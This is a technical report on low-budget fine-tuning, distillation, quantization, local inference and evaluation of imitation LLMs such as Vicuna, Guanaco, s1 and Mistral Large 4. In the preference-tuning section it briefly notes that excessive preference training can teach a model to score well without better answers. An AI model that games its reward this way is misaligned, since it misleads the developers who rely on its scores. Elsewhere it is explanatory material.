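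The program divides the weights into blocks of 64 and stores a scale for each block, so one unusually large weight reduces precision only in its own block. Each scale takes 32 bits, which adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA also compresses the scales, which saves about 3 gigabytes on a model with 65 billion weights. If the graphics card runs short of memory, the program temporarily moves some of Adam's data to the computer's main memory.

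QLoRA stores the model's weights at 4 bits and expands them to 16 bits only when a calculation needs them. It trains the adapters at 16 bits. For the smallest LLaMA, the compressed weights took about 5 gigabytes and the adapters 26 megabytes.

Dettmers and colleagues report that fine-tuning the largest LLaMA normally required more than 780 gigabytes of memory, and that their QLoRA method cut this to under 48. (The first figure is about 12 bytes per weight, which fits a set-up without a 32-bit copy of the weights.) They trained a chat model called Guanaco in several sizes on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples. The version with 65 billion weights took 24 hours on one professional graphics card, and the 33-billion version took under 12 hours on a 24-gigabyte gaming card.

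The compression had little effect on accuracy. Across LLaMA's four sizes and two datasets, QLoRA averaged 53.1 per cent on MMLU's knowledge questions, compared with 53.0 for adapters trained on uncompressed weights. However, the evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning comes from much smaller models, because fully fine-tuning the large ones needed more than one server.

### What the advertised costs leave out

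The advertised costs of Alpaca and Vicuna exclude pretraining, which Meta had already paid for. The table compares each model's fine-tuning time with the pretraining time that Touvron and colleagues reported for its base model.

| Model | Advertised cost | Chip-hours to fine-tune | Chip-hours to pretrain the base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | Under $600 | 24 | 82,432 | 3,400 |
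| Vicuna, 13 billion | About $300 | About 192 | 135,168 | 700 |
| Guanaco, 65 billion | One card for a day | 24 | 1,022,362 | 43,000 |

The ratio for Guanaco is only a rough guide because Guanaco was not trained on an A100. LMSYS published its own cost comparison, but it gave LLaMA's figure in chip-hours and Alpaca's and Vicuna's in dollars, so readers could easily miss the difference in scale.

The two dollar figures also cover different things. Up to $500 of Alpaca's cost was for data and less than $100 for training, whereas Vicuna's $300 was all for training because its data was free. LMSYS also used spot instances, spare computers that cloud companies rent out cheaply but can take back at short notice. Without them, the same training would have cost about $1,000. Pretraining Vicuna's base model would have cost roughly $210,000 at spot prices or $700,000 at regular prices.

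Neither advertised figure includes wages, and Alpaca's covers only an initial training run. LLaMA's chip-hours also exclude the experiments done before the final runs.

### Preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but no bad ones to avoid. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with a reward model and reinforcement learning, which requires several models in memory and a lot of generated text. Small projects more often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference so that the new model doesn't drift too far from it. With LoRA, switching off the adapter gives the reference model, so the program doesn't need a second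 copy.

A model can supply the preferences too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek's V3 model to judge each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that, overall, the winning answers were about as long as the losing ones. It used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, but pairs like these would also work for DPO.

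Too much preference training can teach a model to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

### Reproducing reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, wrote long reasoning traces before answering and did much better than earlier models at mathematics. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could produce similar behaviour without example traces. It gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results in the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

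This method required far more than a small budget. The model has 671 billion weights, and its training used about 5.3 million attempted solutions (512 in each of 10,400 steps), some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. R1's training added supervised fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

Copying the result was much cheaper. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

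In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how few examples fine-tuning needs. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The table shows the percentage correct on AIME 2024, on 500 other competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. All the models in the first six rows have 32 billion weights.

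| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to reason longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Not disclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

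AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so s1's gain from fine-tuning was seven more correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues stressed that s1 beat o1-preview at competition mathematics, but s1 was well behind on the science questions.

The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out the work of choosing them. The team collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a trace for each. It then removed faulty examples and most questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. It sampled the 1,000 from what remained, across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with longer traces. A model trained on a random 1,000 from the quality-filtered pool scored 36.7 per cent on AIME. A model trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the chosen 1,000, but training it took 394 chip-hours.

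Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that their examples merely activated this ability. Two results support this. Qwen solved 84 per cent of the general mathematics problems before the extra training, and a checker judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 traces correct. But activation is probably not the whole explanation, since the distilled R1 model did much better with 800 times as many examples. At the rate for the 59,000-example run, training on 800,000 would take about 5,300 chip-hours, or two weeks on the same 16 chips. The teacher may matter as well. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used equal amounts of data, but Sky-T1's came from an early version of Alibaba's QwQ and Bespoke-32B's from the stronger R1.

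To make s1 reason longer, the team blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which sometimes led the model to find a mistake. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, and the team presented this as a reproduction of o1's behaviour. Wu (2025) objected in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of the rise comes from cutting the reasoning short. A model does worse when it has to stop early, so accuracy rises with length even if extra reasoning adds little. The s1 results partly support this. Adding "Wait" twice let the model solve one more AIME problem, and the benefit levelled off after six times. Wu notes that models such as R1, by contrast, learn to use longer reasoning during reinforcement learning and so exceed their earlier best performance.

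TinyZero, released by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in January 2025, shows more directly what the base model contributes. The project repeated R1-Zero's method for under $30, using small Qwen2.5 base models and one or two graphics cards. The task was a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model with 3 billion weights learned to try combinations and check them, while the one with half a billion failed to learn. The test was narrow, but it suggests that reinforcement learning needs a base model that at least occasionally succeeds.

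### Projects since late 2025

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is probably the best-documented open training project of late 2025. The project as a whole was not low-budget, but the institute published the data, code and intermediate weights for supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so an outsider can repeat one stage without paying for the others.

Smaller projects often start from a model that someone else has distilled. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses a distilled R1 model with 8 billion weights, small enough to fine-tune on one graphics card. The paper names Qwen2.5 as the underlying model, but Qwen2.5 has no 8-billion version, and the 36 layers the paper describes match Qwen3-8B. Such mistakes matter to anyone repeating the work, because the base model determines the licence, the chat format and much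 of the fine-tuned model's ability.

### Common failures

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning something it can apply to new requests. Small datasets make this more likely because developers tend to go through them several times. Overfitting usually shows when the loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on examples held back for testing. Stopping earlier or making smaller adjustments to the weights often helps. Dettmers and colleagues could reuse most of their settings from the smallest LLaMA on larger ones, but halved the size of the adjustments for the two largest. NEFTune, the other technique in the 2026 paper's title, adds random noise to the model's input during training to make memorising harder.

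Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the dataset doesn't exercise. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA on eight datasets and tested its knowledge with MMLU. Three of the datasets lowered the smallest model's score, while seven lowered that of the largest, which had started with a higher score. Self-Instruct did the most damage, lowering the largest model's score from 63.4 to 56.7 per cent. All of these runs used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights, so freezing them does not prevent the loss, although removing the adapter reverses it. Developers can detect the problem by testing the model on tasks unlike the training data before and after fine-tuning, and can often reduce it by mixing in examples of the missing skills.

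A wrong chat format is easier to fix but can make a good model look broken. The program turns a conversation into a single text, with markers to show who is speaking and where each message ends. If the markers used in training differ from those used later, the model may ignore instructions, write the user's next message itself or fail to stop. A common version of this mistake is to use the end marker as padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length, and then leave padding out of the loss. This leaves out the real end markers too, so the model never learns to finish an answer.

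## Running a chat model on consumer hardware

Running a finished model takes much less memory than training it, because the program no longer needs gradients or Adam's averages. Two short calculations show whether the model fits in a given machine's memory and the fastest it could answer there.

### Memory

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + cache

A model's size is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for many laptops and gaming cards, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Published file sizes closely match this formula. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, reports that the model has 119 billion weights and 242 gigabytes of files, and the formula predicts 238 gigabytes at 16 bits.

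The cache holds the conversation. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model consults when it writes later tokens. The program keeps these lists so that it doesn't have to compute them again:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × numbers per list × tokens × bytes per number

The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, each token takes about half a megabyte of memory. A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest that LLaMA accepts, takes about 1.1 gigabytes. Newer models use shorter lists but accept far longer conversations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs a quarter as much memory per token, but a conversation of the maximum length, about 128,000 tokens, would still take about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights at 16 bits.

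Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed through its API on 6 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 29 October, so anyone can download them. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, citing the technical documentation, says the model has about 1,050 billion weights, of which 52 billion are active at a time. The model contains 128 small networks, the experts, and selects four of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. The selection changes from token to token, so all the experts have to be in memory.

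At 4 bits, the formula gives 525 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the actual 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, which works out to about 4.6 bits per weight. Most of the difference probably comes from the scales that 4-bit formats store alongside the weights. A buyer should therefore add at least a tenth to the formula's result.

### Speed

To write one token, the program has to read every active weight from memory. On a machine with one user, the processor usually finishes its arithmetic before the next weights arrive, so the memory sets the pace:

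tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. An ordinary recent laptop can read around 90 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, about 1,800. The table applies the formula to both but leaves out the cache, which the program also has to read.

| Model | Size of weights | Read per token | Limit at 90 GB/s | Limit at 1,800 GB/s |
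|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 16 bits | 14 GB | 14 GB | 6 tokens/s | 129 tokens/s |
| 7 billion weights, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 26 tokens/s | 514 tokens/s |
| Mistral Small 4, 4 bits | 60 GB | 3 GB | 30 tokens/s | 600 tokens/s |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 525 GB | 26 GB | 3 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |

The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold either Mistral model. The last column shows only what memory of that speed would allow. Mistral Small 4 has only 6 billion active weights, so it suits a machine with plenty of fairly slow memory. Apple's laptops come with up to 128 gigabytes of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip, which is enough for the model at 4 bits.

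Six tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, so all but the slowest of these combinations are fast enough for ordinary chat. Reasoning models need more speed. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before its final answer, the user waits at least 52 minutes at 6 tokens a second and 13 minutes at 26.

A model that is slightly too big for the graphics card can still run if some of its layers are kept in the computer's main memory, but it runs much more slowly. Suppose a model reads 40 gigabytes per token and the card holds 24 of them. Reading the card's share at 1,000 gigabytes a second takes 0.024 seconds, and reading the other 16 gigabytes from main memory at 90 gigabytes a second takes 0.178 seconds. The model therefore writes at most five tokens a second, compared with 25 if everything fitted on the card.

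The limit applies to writing one token at a time. When the program reads a prompt, it processes many tokens in each pass through the weights, so arithmetic speed matters more. Speculative decoding speeds up writing by also processing several tokens per pass. A small model drafts the tokens, and the large one checks them together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

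Fewer bits per weight improve both results, since the model takes up less room and the program has less to read. The cost is precision. Most formats store the weights in blocks with a scale each, as QLoRA does. Take a block of four weights:

0.12, −0.70, 0.33, 0.04

Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program divides the largest weight ignoring sign, 0.7, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It divides every weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 1, −7, 3 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0, each within 0.04 of the original weight.

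If the block also contained a weight of 2.8, the scale would be 0.4, and the first four weights would come back as 0, −0.8, 0.4 and 0. The largest error would rise to 0.12, and the first weight would be rounded to zero. Smaller blocks limit how many weights one large value can affect, but they need more scales. A common arrangement uses blocks of 32 weights with a 16-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale.

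Rounding each weight to the nearest value keeps the weights as accurate as possible, but a user cares about the model's output. GPTQ, a method that Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2022, therefore chooses the rounded weights Ŵ for each matrix W to make this quantity small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

X is the input to the matrix when the model processes sample texts, so the formula measures how much rounding changes the matrix's output. GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far.

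For example, suppose two weights are both 0.34, the available values are multiples of 0.1, and the two inputs are nearly always equal. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.68. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. The output is then 0.7, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. This works only because the inputs vary together. GPTQ uses the sample texts to estimate how closely inputs vary together, so a model may lose more accuracy on text unlike the samples.

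Researchers often measure the damage from quantization by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Frantar and colleagues tested Meta's OPT model with 175 billion weights, which had a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised it to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it to only 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity in the thousands, while GPTQ kept it at 8.68.

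Small models tolerate less compression. The developers of llama.cpp, the program that Willison ran on his laptop, measured the smallest LLaMA in their own block formats. Its perplexity was about 5.9 at 16 bits and rose by roughly 0.05 at 4 bits, 0.25 at 3 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits, so most of the loss came from going below 4 bits.

Perplexity can miss damage to particular skills, so later studies tested models on tasks. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than half a million evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. The models lost essentially no accuracy in an 8-bit floating-point format and 1 to 3 per cent with 8-bit whole numbers, while 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit ones. Long reasoning might be more fragile, because one error can spoil the steps after it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*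 and found almost no loss with 4-bit weights, but a serious risk of lower accuracy with fewer bits.

NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, maintains the accuracy of Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights, by using small blocks with 8-bit scales. The claim fits the independent results, though NVIDIA sells the chips that benefit from the format. There is much less evidence about the accuracy of the most heavily compressed files. The software company Unsloth offers Mistral Large 4 in versions it labels 1-bit, at 233 gigabytes, and 2-bit, at 302 to 378 gigabytes. Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of what these versions lose. The labels are also approximate, since the 1-bit version uses nearly 1.8 bits per weight.

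### llama.cpp and Ollama

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, started GGML, a library for the arithmetic inside neural networks, in September 2022. He released the first version of llama.cpp on 10 March 2023, a week after the LLaMA leak, having already written a similar program to run OpenAI's speech-recognition model on ordinary computers. He wrote llama.cpp in C and C++ with no other software required, so it ran on a plain processor. Later versions added support for graphics cards and could split a model between the card and main memory.

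In August 2023 the project introduced GGUF, a file format that holds the weights together with the model's vocabulary, maximum conversation length and other settings, so users no longer had to assemble these parts themselves. Volunteers and companies now convert most new open-weight models to GGUF at several levels of compression.

Other developers built easier programs on top of llama.cpp. The best known are LM Studio, a desktop application, and Ollama, which Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang first released in July 2023. With Ollama, a user gets from download to first answer in four steps:

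1. The user installs Ollama on a Windows, Mac or Linux computer and types "ollama run" followed by the name of a model.
2. Ollama downloads the model unless it is already on the disk. The standard version usually has between 4 and 5 bits per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights is a download of about 4 gigabytes.
3. The program loads as many layers as it can onto the graphics card and puts the rest in main memory.
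4. The user types a question. Ollama wraps it in the chat format that the model learned in fine-tuning, and the answer appears token by token.

After the download, none of this needs an internet connection or an account with the model's developer. Ollama also gives other programs on the computer an API like those of proprietary services, so software written for a paid model can often switch to a local one with small changes. By July 2026, Ollama had nearly 9 million users. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

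By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners change this setting and expose the model to the whole internet, often unintentionally. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding many such servers. Strangers can use these models at the owner's expense. If any record of their requests exists, it is on the owner's machine.

### How long frontier performance takes to reach one graphics card

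Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, an RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 at the time.

Epoch first worked out the largest model that such a card could hold, at 0.54 bytes per weight, a typical average for 4-bit formats. For the previous top card, the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090, the sum comes to:

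14.6 GB for 27 billion weights + 7.1 GB of cache + 2.1 GB for the running program = 23.8 GB

The same method gives about 40 billion weights for the RTX 5090. Epoch then took the best open-weight models within these limits and fitted a straight line through their scores over time. It fitted another through the scores of the best models of any size and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

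| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

One example of this pattern is EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights that the Korean company LG released in July 2025. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

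These four results are less independent than they seem, because the composite index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. LM Arena, which doesn't overlap with the others, shows by far the longest lag. Epoch warns that makers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. But small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena while frontier models were gaining 80, so the gap there was closing.

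The estimated lag also depends on the choice of hardware limit. Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card, which excludes sparse models such as Mistral Small 4 that run well with most of their weights in main memory. Including these would shorten the lag a little, while allowing for longer answers would lengthen it. Epoch assumed conversations of about 8,000 tokens but notes that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens of output, which would bring the cache to about 16 gigabytes. By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 would then hold a model of only about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Epoch's figure overestimates the cache for newer models with shorter lists of keys and values.

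Epoch repeated the finding in its review of 2025 as "a year or less" and does not appear to have recalculated it since. Its newer work covers open-weight models of any size, which have trailed proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of those models are far too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

A more recent forecast is less optimistic about home use. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, then one of the leading Chinese open-weight models, in about 18 months. He called this conservative. But GLM-5.2 was probably some months behind the best proprietary models, so his forecast implies a total lag of more than a year and a half, well beyond Epoch's range. The forecast was a personal judgement, not based on a fitted trend, and a new calculation using 2026 models would be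 more useful than either figure.

### What still needs a server

Almost no home has the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory is too small for that version, though it could load the 2-bit versions.

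Long conversations can exceed a home machine's memory even when the weights fit, because the model's cache grows with the conversation. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, enough for several long books or a large codebase. If its cache used as much memory per token as the small Llama 3.1 model's, a million tokens would take about 130 gigabytes. Developers can shrink the cache by storing it in fewer bits or by designing models that keep less of it, but both can make the model worse at using what it read earlier.

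Running many agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) at once multiplies the cache again, because each agent needs its own. Twenty agents with 16 gigabytes of cache each would need 320 gigabytes on top of the weights. The agents can share one copy of the weights, which makes a server much more efficient because each time it reads the weights, it can generate a token for every conversation.

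Mixtures of experts also lose some of their advantage when a computer runs many conversations at once. A single conversation uses only four of Mistral Large 4's 128 selectable experts at each step. If 32 conversations chose experts at random, together they would use about 64 per cent of them, so the program would have to read most of the model at every step. A data centre can spread the experts over many fast chips, but a home computer with slow memory cannot, so a sparse model that is fast enough for one person may be far too slow for a group of agents.

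Someone without the hardware to run Mistral Large 4 at home can rent data-centre chips by the hour from a cloud company and run it on those. If a B200 costs $5 an hour, four cost $20, and the price of one RTX 5090 would pay for about 125 hours on all four. The renter needs no special building or power supply, and can download the 610-gigabyte file over the cloud company's fast connection instead of waiting most of a day for it at home.

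For ordinary questions, renting a whole machine is wasteful. Mistral's own API charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so $20 buys 9.5 million tokens, far more than one person could use in an hour. Renting makes sense for someone who has a great deal of work to run at once, or who wants to avoid the API because their data is confidential, they have fine-tuned the model themselves, or the provider would block their requests. Since people can rent machines, the hardware that fits in a home is a poor guide to what someone with a few hundred dollars can do with published weights.

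Unlike a home computer, a rented machine leaves one point of control, because the cloud company can close the customer's account and usually has their name and payment details. But the company rents to many customers for many purposes and does not normally inspect what they run, so it would have to know which customers to look for.

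## Testing whether a copy matches the original

Anyone who builds or uses an imitation model needs to know how closely it matches the original. The original's developer also needs to know this to judge how much of its advantage it has lost. In 2023 the makers of imitation models often gave a percentage. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and Dettmers and colleagues claimed that their largest Guanaco model reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's performance. These figures do not mean that the models could do 90 or 99 per cent of what ChatGPT could do.

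### How the makers calculated the percentages

LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play, estimation and programming. For each question, it put two chatbots' answers into one prompt and had GPT-4 give each a mark out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It then divided the totals:

Vicuna's marks ÷ ChatGPT's marks = 638 ÷ 693 = 92 per cent

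Vicuna averaged 8.0 per question and ChatGPT 8.7. The ratio of these averages would measure relative ability only if a mark of zero meant no ability and every extra mark were worth the same. But GPT-4 gave an average of 6.4 to the LLaMA base model, which barely follows instructions. If 5 were the real bottom of the scale, the same marks would put Vicuna at 81 per cent of ChatGPT.

Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. It got 638 marks alongside ChatGPT and 704 alongside Alpaca, so GPT-4 was apparently marking the two answers partly against each other. Vicuna does less well on a simple count of wins. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55 per cent of the questions and rated Vicuna's as equal or better on the other 45 per cent. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics.

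For Guanaco, Dettmers and colleagues used the same 80 questions but ran the test in both orders, because GPT-4 gave higher marks to whichever answer it read first. Guanaco scored 96.7 per cent of ChatGPT's total when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9 per cent when its own came first. The published figure is the average, 99.3 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.

The same team's other results show how little this figure covers. Guanaco scored 62.2 per cent on MMLU's knowledge questions, slightly below its base model's 63.4. Another version of that base model, fine-tuned on a collection of older language tasks called FLAN v2, scored highest on MMLU, at 63.9 per cent, but reached only 48.4 per cent of ChatGPT's score on the chat questions. When GPT-4 compared answers to 953 OpenAssistant requests, it ranked ChatGPT slightly above Guanaco instead of below. Dettmers and colleagues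 concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

The QLoRA paper also includes some of Guanaco's mistakes. When asked to factorise 1833, Guanaco called the number prime and then gave the factors 2 × 3² × 17, which multiply to 306. The paper's correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, because it equals 2,193. The right answer is 3 × 13 × 47. Even experts looking for errors can miss one in a confident answer.

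### The False Promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built imitations of ChatGPT to vary the data and the base model separately. Their base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. Across the study, the training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

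About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team left out programming and non-English prompts because the workers could not judge them reliably, so the test skipped some of the skills on which an imitation was most likely to fail.

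Benchmarks gave a very different result. The team used MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Broad imitation raised none of these scores above the base model's, however much data the team added, and it lowered some. The table shows the percentage correct on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
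|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions similar to the test's | 22 | 27 |

The last row is the study's example of task-specific imitation. The team gave ChatGPT ten questions and answers from the benchmark's validation set and had it generate 6,000 similar ones. Training on these raised the larger model's score by 7 points, closing part of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is far more feasible than copying everything a model can do.

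The answer format probably exaggerates this contrast. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference, so a model that imitates ChatGPT's conversational style can lose marks for a correct answer. A model trained to give short answers can gain marks without knowing anything new, and 6,000 examples are too few to teach it most of the facts the test covers. Format is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on HumanEval, which checks whether the model's program works.

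To find out why the crowd workers had rated the imitations so generously, the team measured how closely the imitations followed ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Feature | LLaMA base model | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
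| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the team asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a program's behaviour according to the total reward that followed each action, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that the program can learn from the difference between expected and actual reward. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The imitation's answer was wrong, but it had the same structure, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, so a reader who doesn't know the subject would have almost no way to tell the two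 apart. The imitation's errors included the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

A larger base model helped far more than extra data. Benchmark scores and ratings both rose steadily as the base model grew from 1.5 to 13 billion weights, whereas the ratings soon levelled off as the team added conversations. Gudibande and colleagues inferred that a company with a much stronger base model faces little risk from imitators. A company that fine-tunes a publicly available model on private data is more exposed, because an imitator can start from the same base.

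The researchers acknowledged two limits of the study. Some of the test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would make the gap look too large. They also tried only supervised fine-tuning on data that was easy to collect, and more careful data selection might have worked better.

### A wider test of skills

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned LLaMA models against ChatGPT and GPT-4 on a broader set of skills. They trained their main model, Tülu, on a mixture of seven datasets. The table gives the results for the 65-billion-weight version.

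| Test | LLaMA base model | Tülu | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 58.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| School mathematics | 50.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| General reasoning | 58.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 88.0 |
| Reading in 11 languages | 56.8 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 |
| Programming | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
| Preferred by GPT-4 to text-davinci-003 | – | 61.8 | 83.6 | 93.5 |

The base model's scores make it possible to work out how much the fine-tuning contributed:

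share of the gap closed = (copy − base model) ÷ (original − base model)

Tülu closed 35 per cent of the gap to ChatGPT in mathematics, 6 per cent in programming and 5 per cent in knowledge. It fell further behind in general reasoning. Reading had no gap to close because the base model already scored higher than ChatGPT.

The study's headline figures are 87 per cent of ChatGPT's performance and 73 per cent of GPT-4's. They come from picking the best fine-tuned model for each test and averaging the results, so no single model achieved them. Tülu's average score of 56.7 is 78 per cent of ChatGPT's and 65 per cent of GPT-4's. A serious weakness can also be hard to see in an average like this. In programming, the best large model reached only 64 per cent of ChatGPT's score, but a good result in reading partly offset this in the average.

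Wang and colleagues agreed that the base model matters most but disputed the claim that imitation teaches only style. In their tests, ShareGPT conversations, the main ingredient of Gudibande and colleagues' data, raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's knowledge score by 7 points and nearly doubled its mathematics score. About two-thirds of the knowledge gain may come from learning the answer format. Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples in that test, and a base model needs examples to see what kind of answer to give. When Dettmers and colleagues showed the same base model five examples, it scored 4.6 points higher without any fine-tuning. The mathematics gain is harder to explain this way, because the base model and the fine-tuned one both saw eight worked examples.

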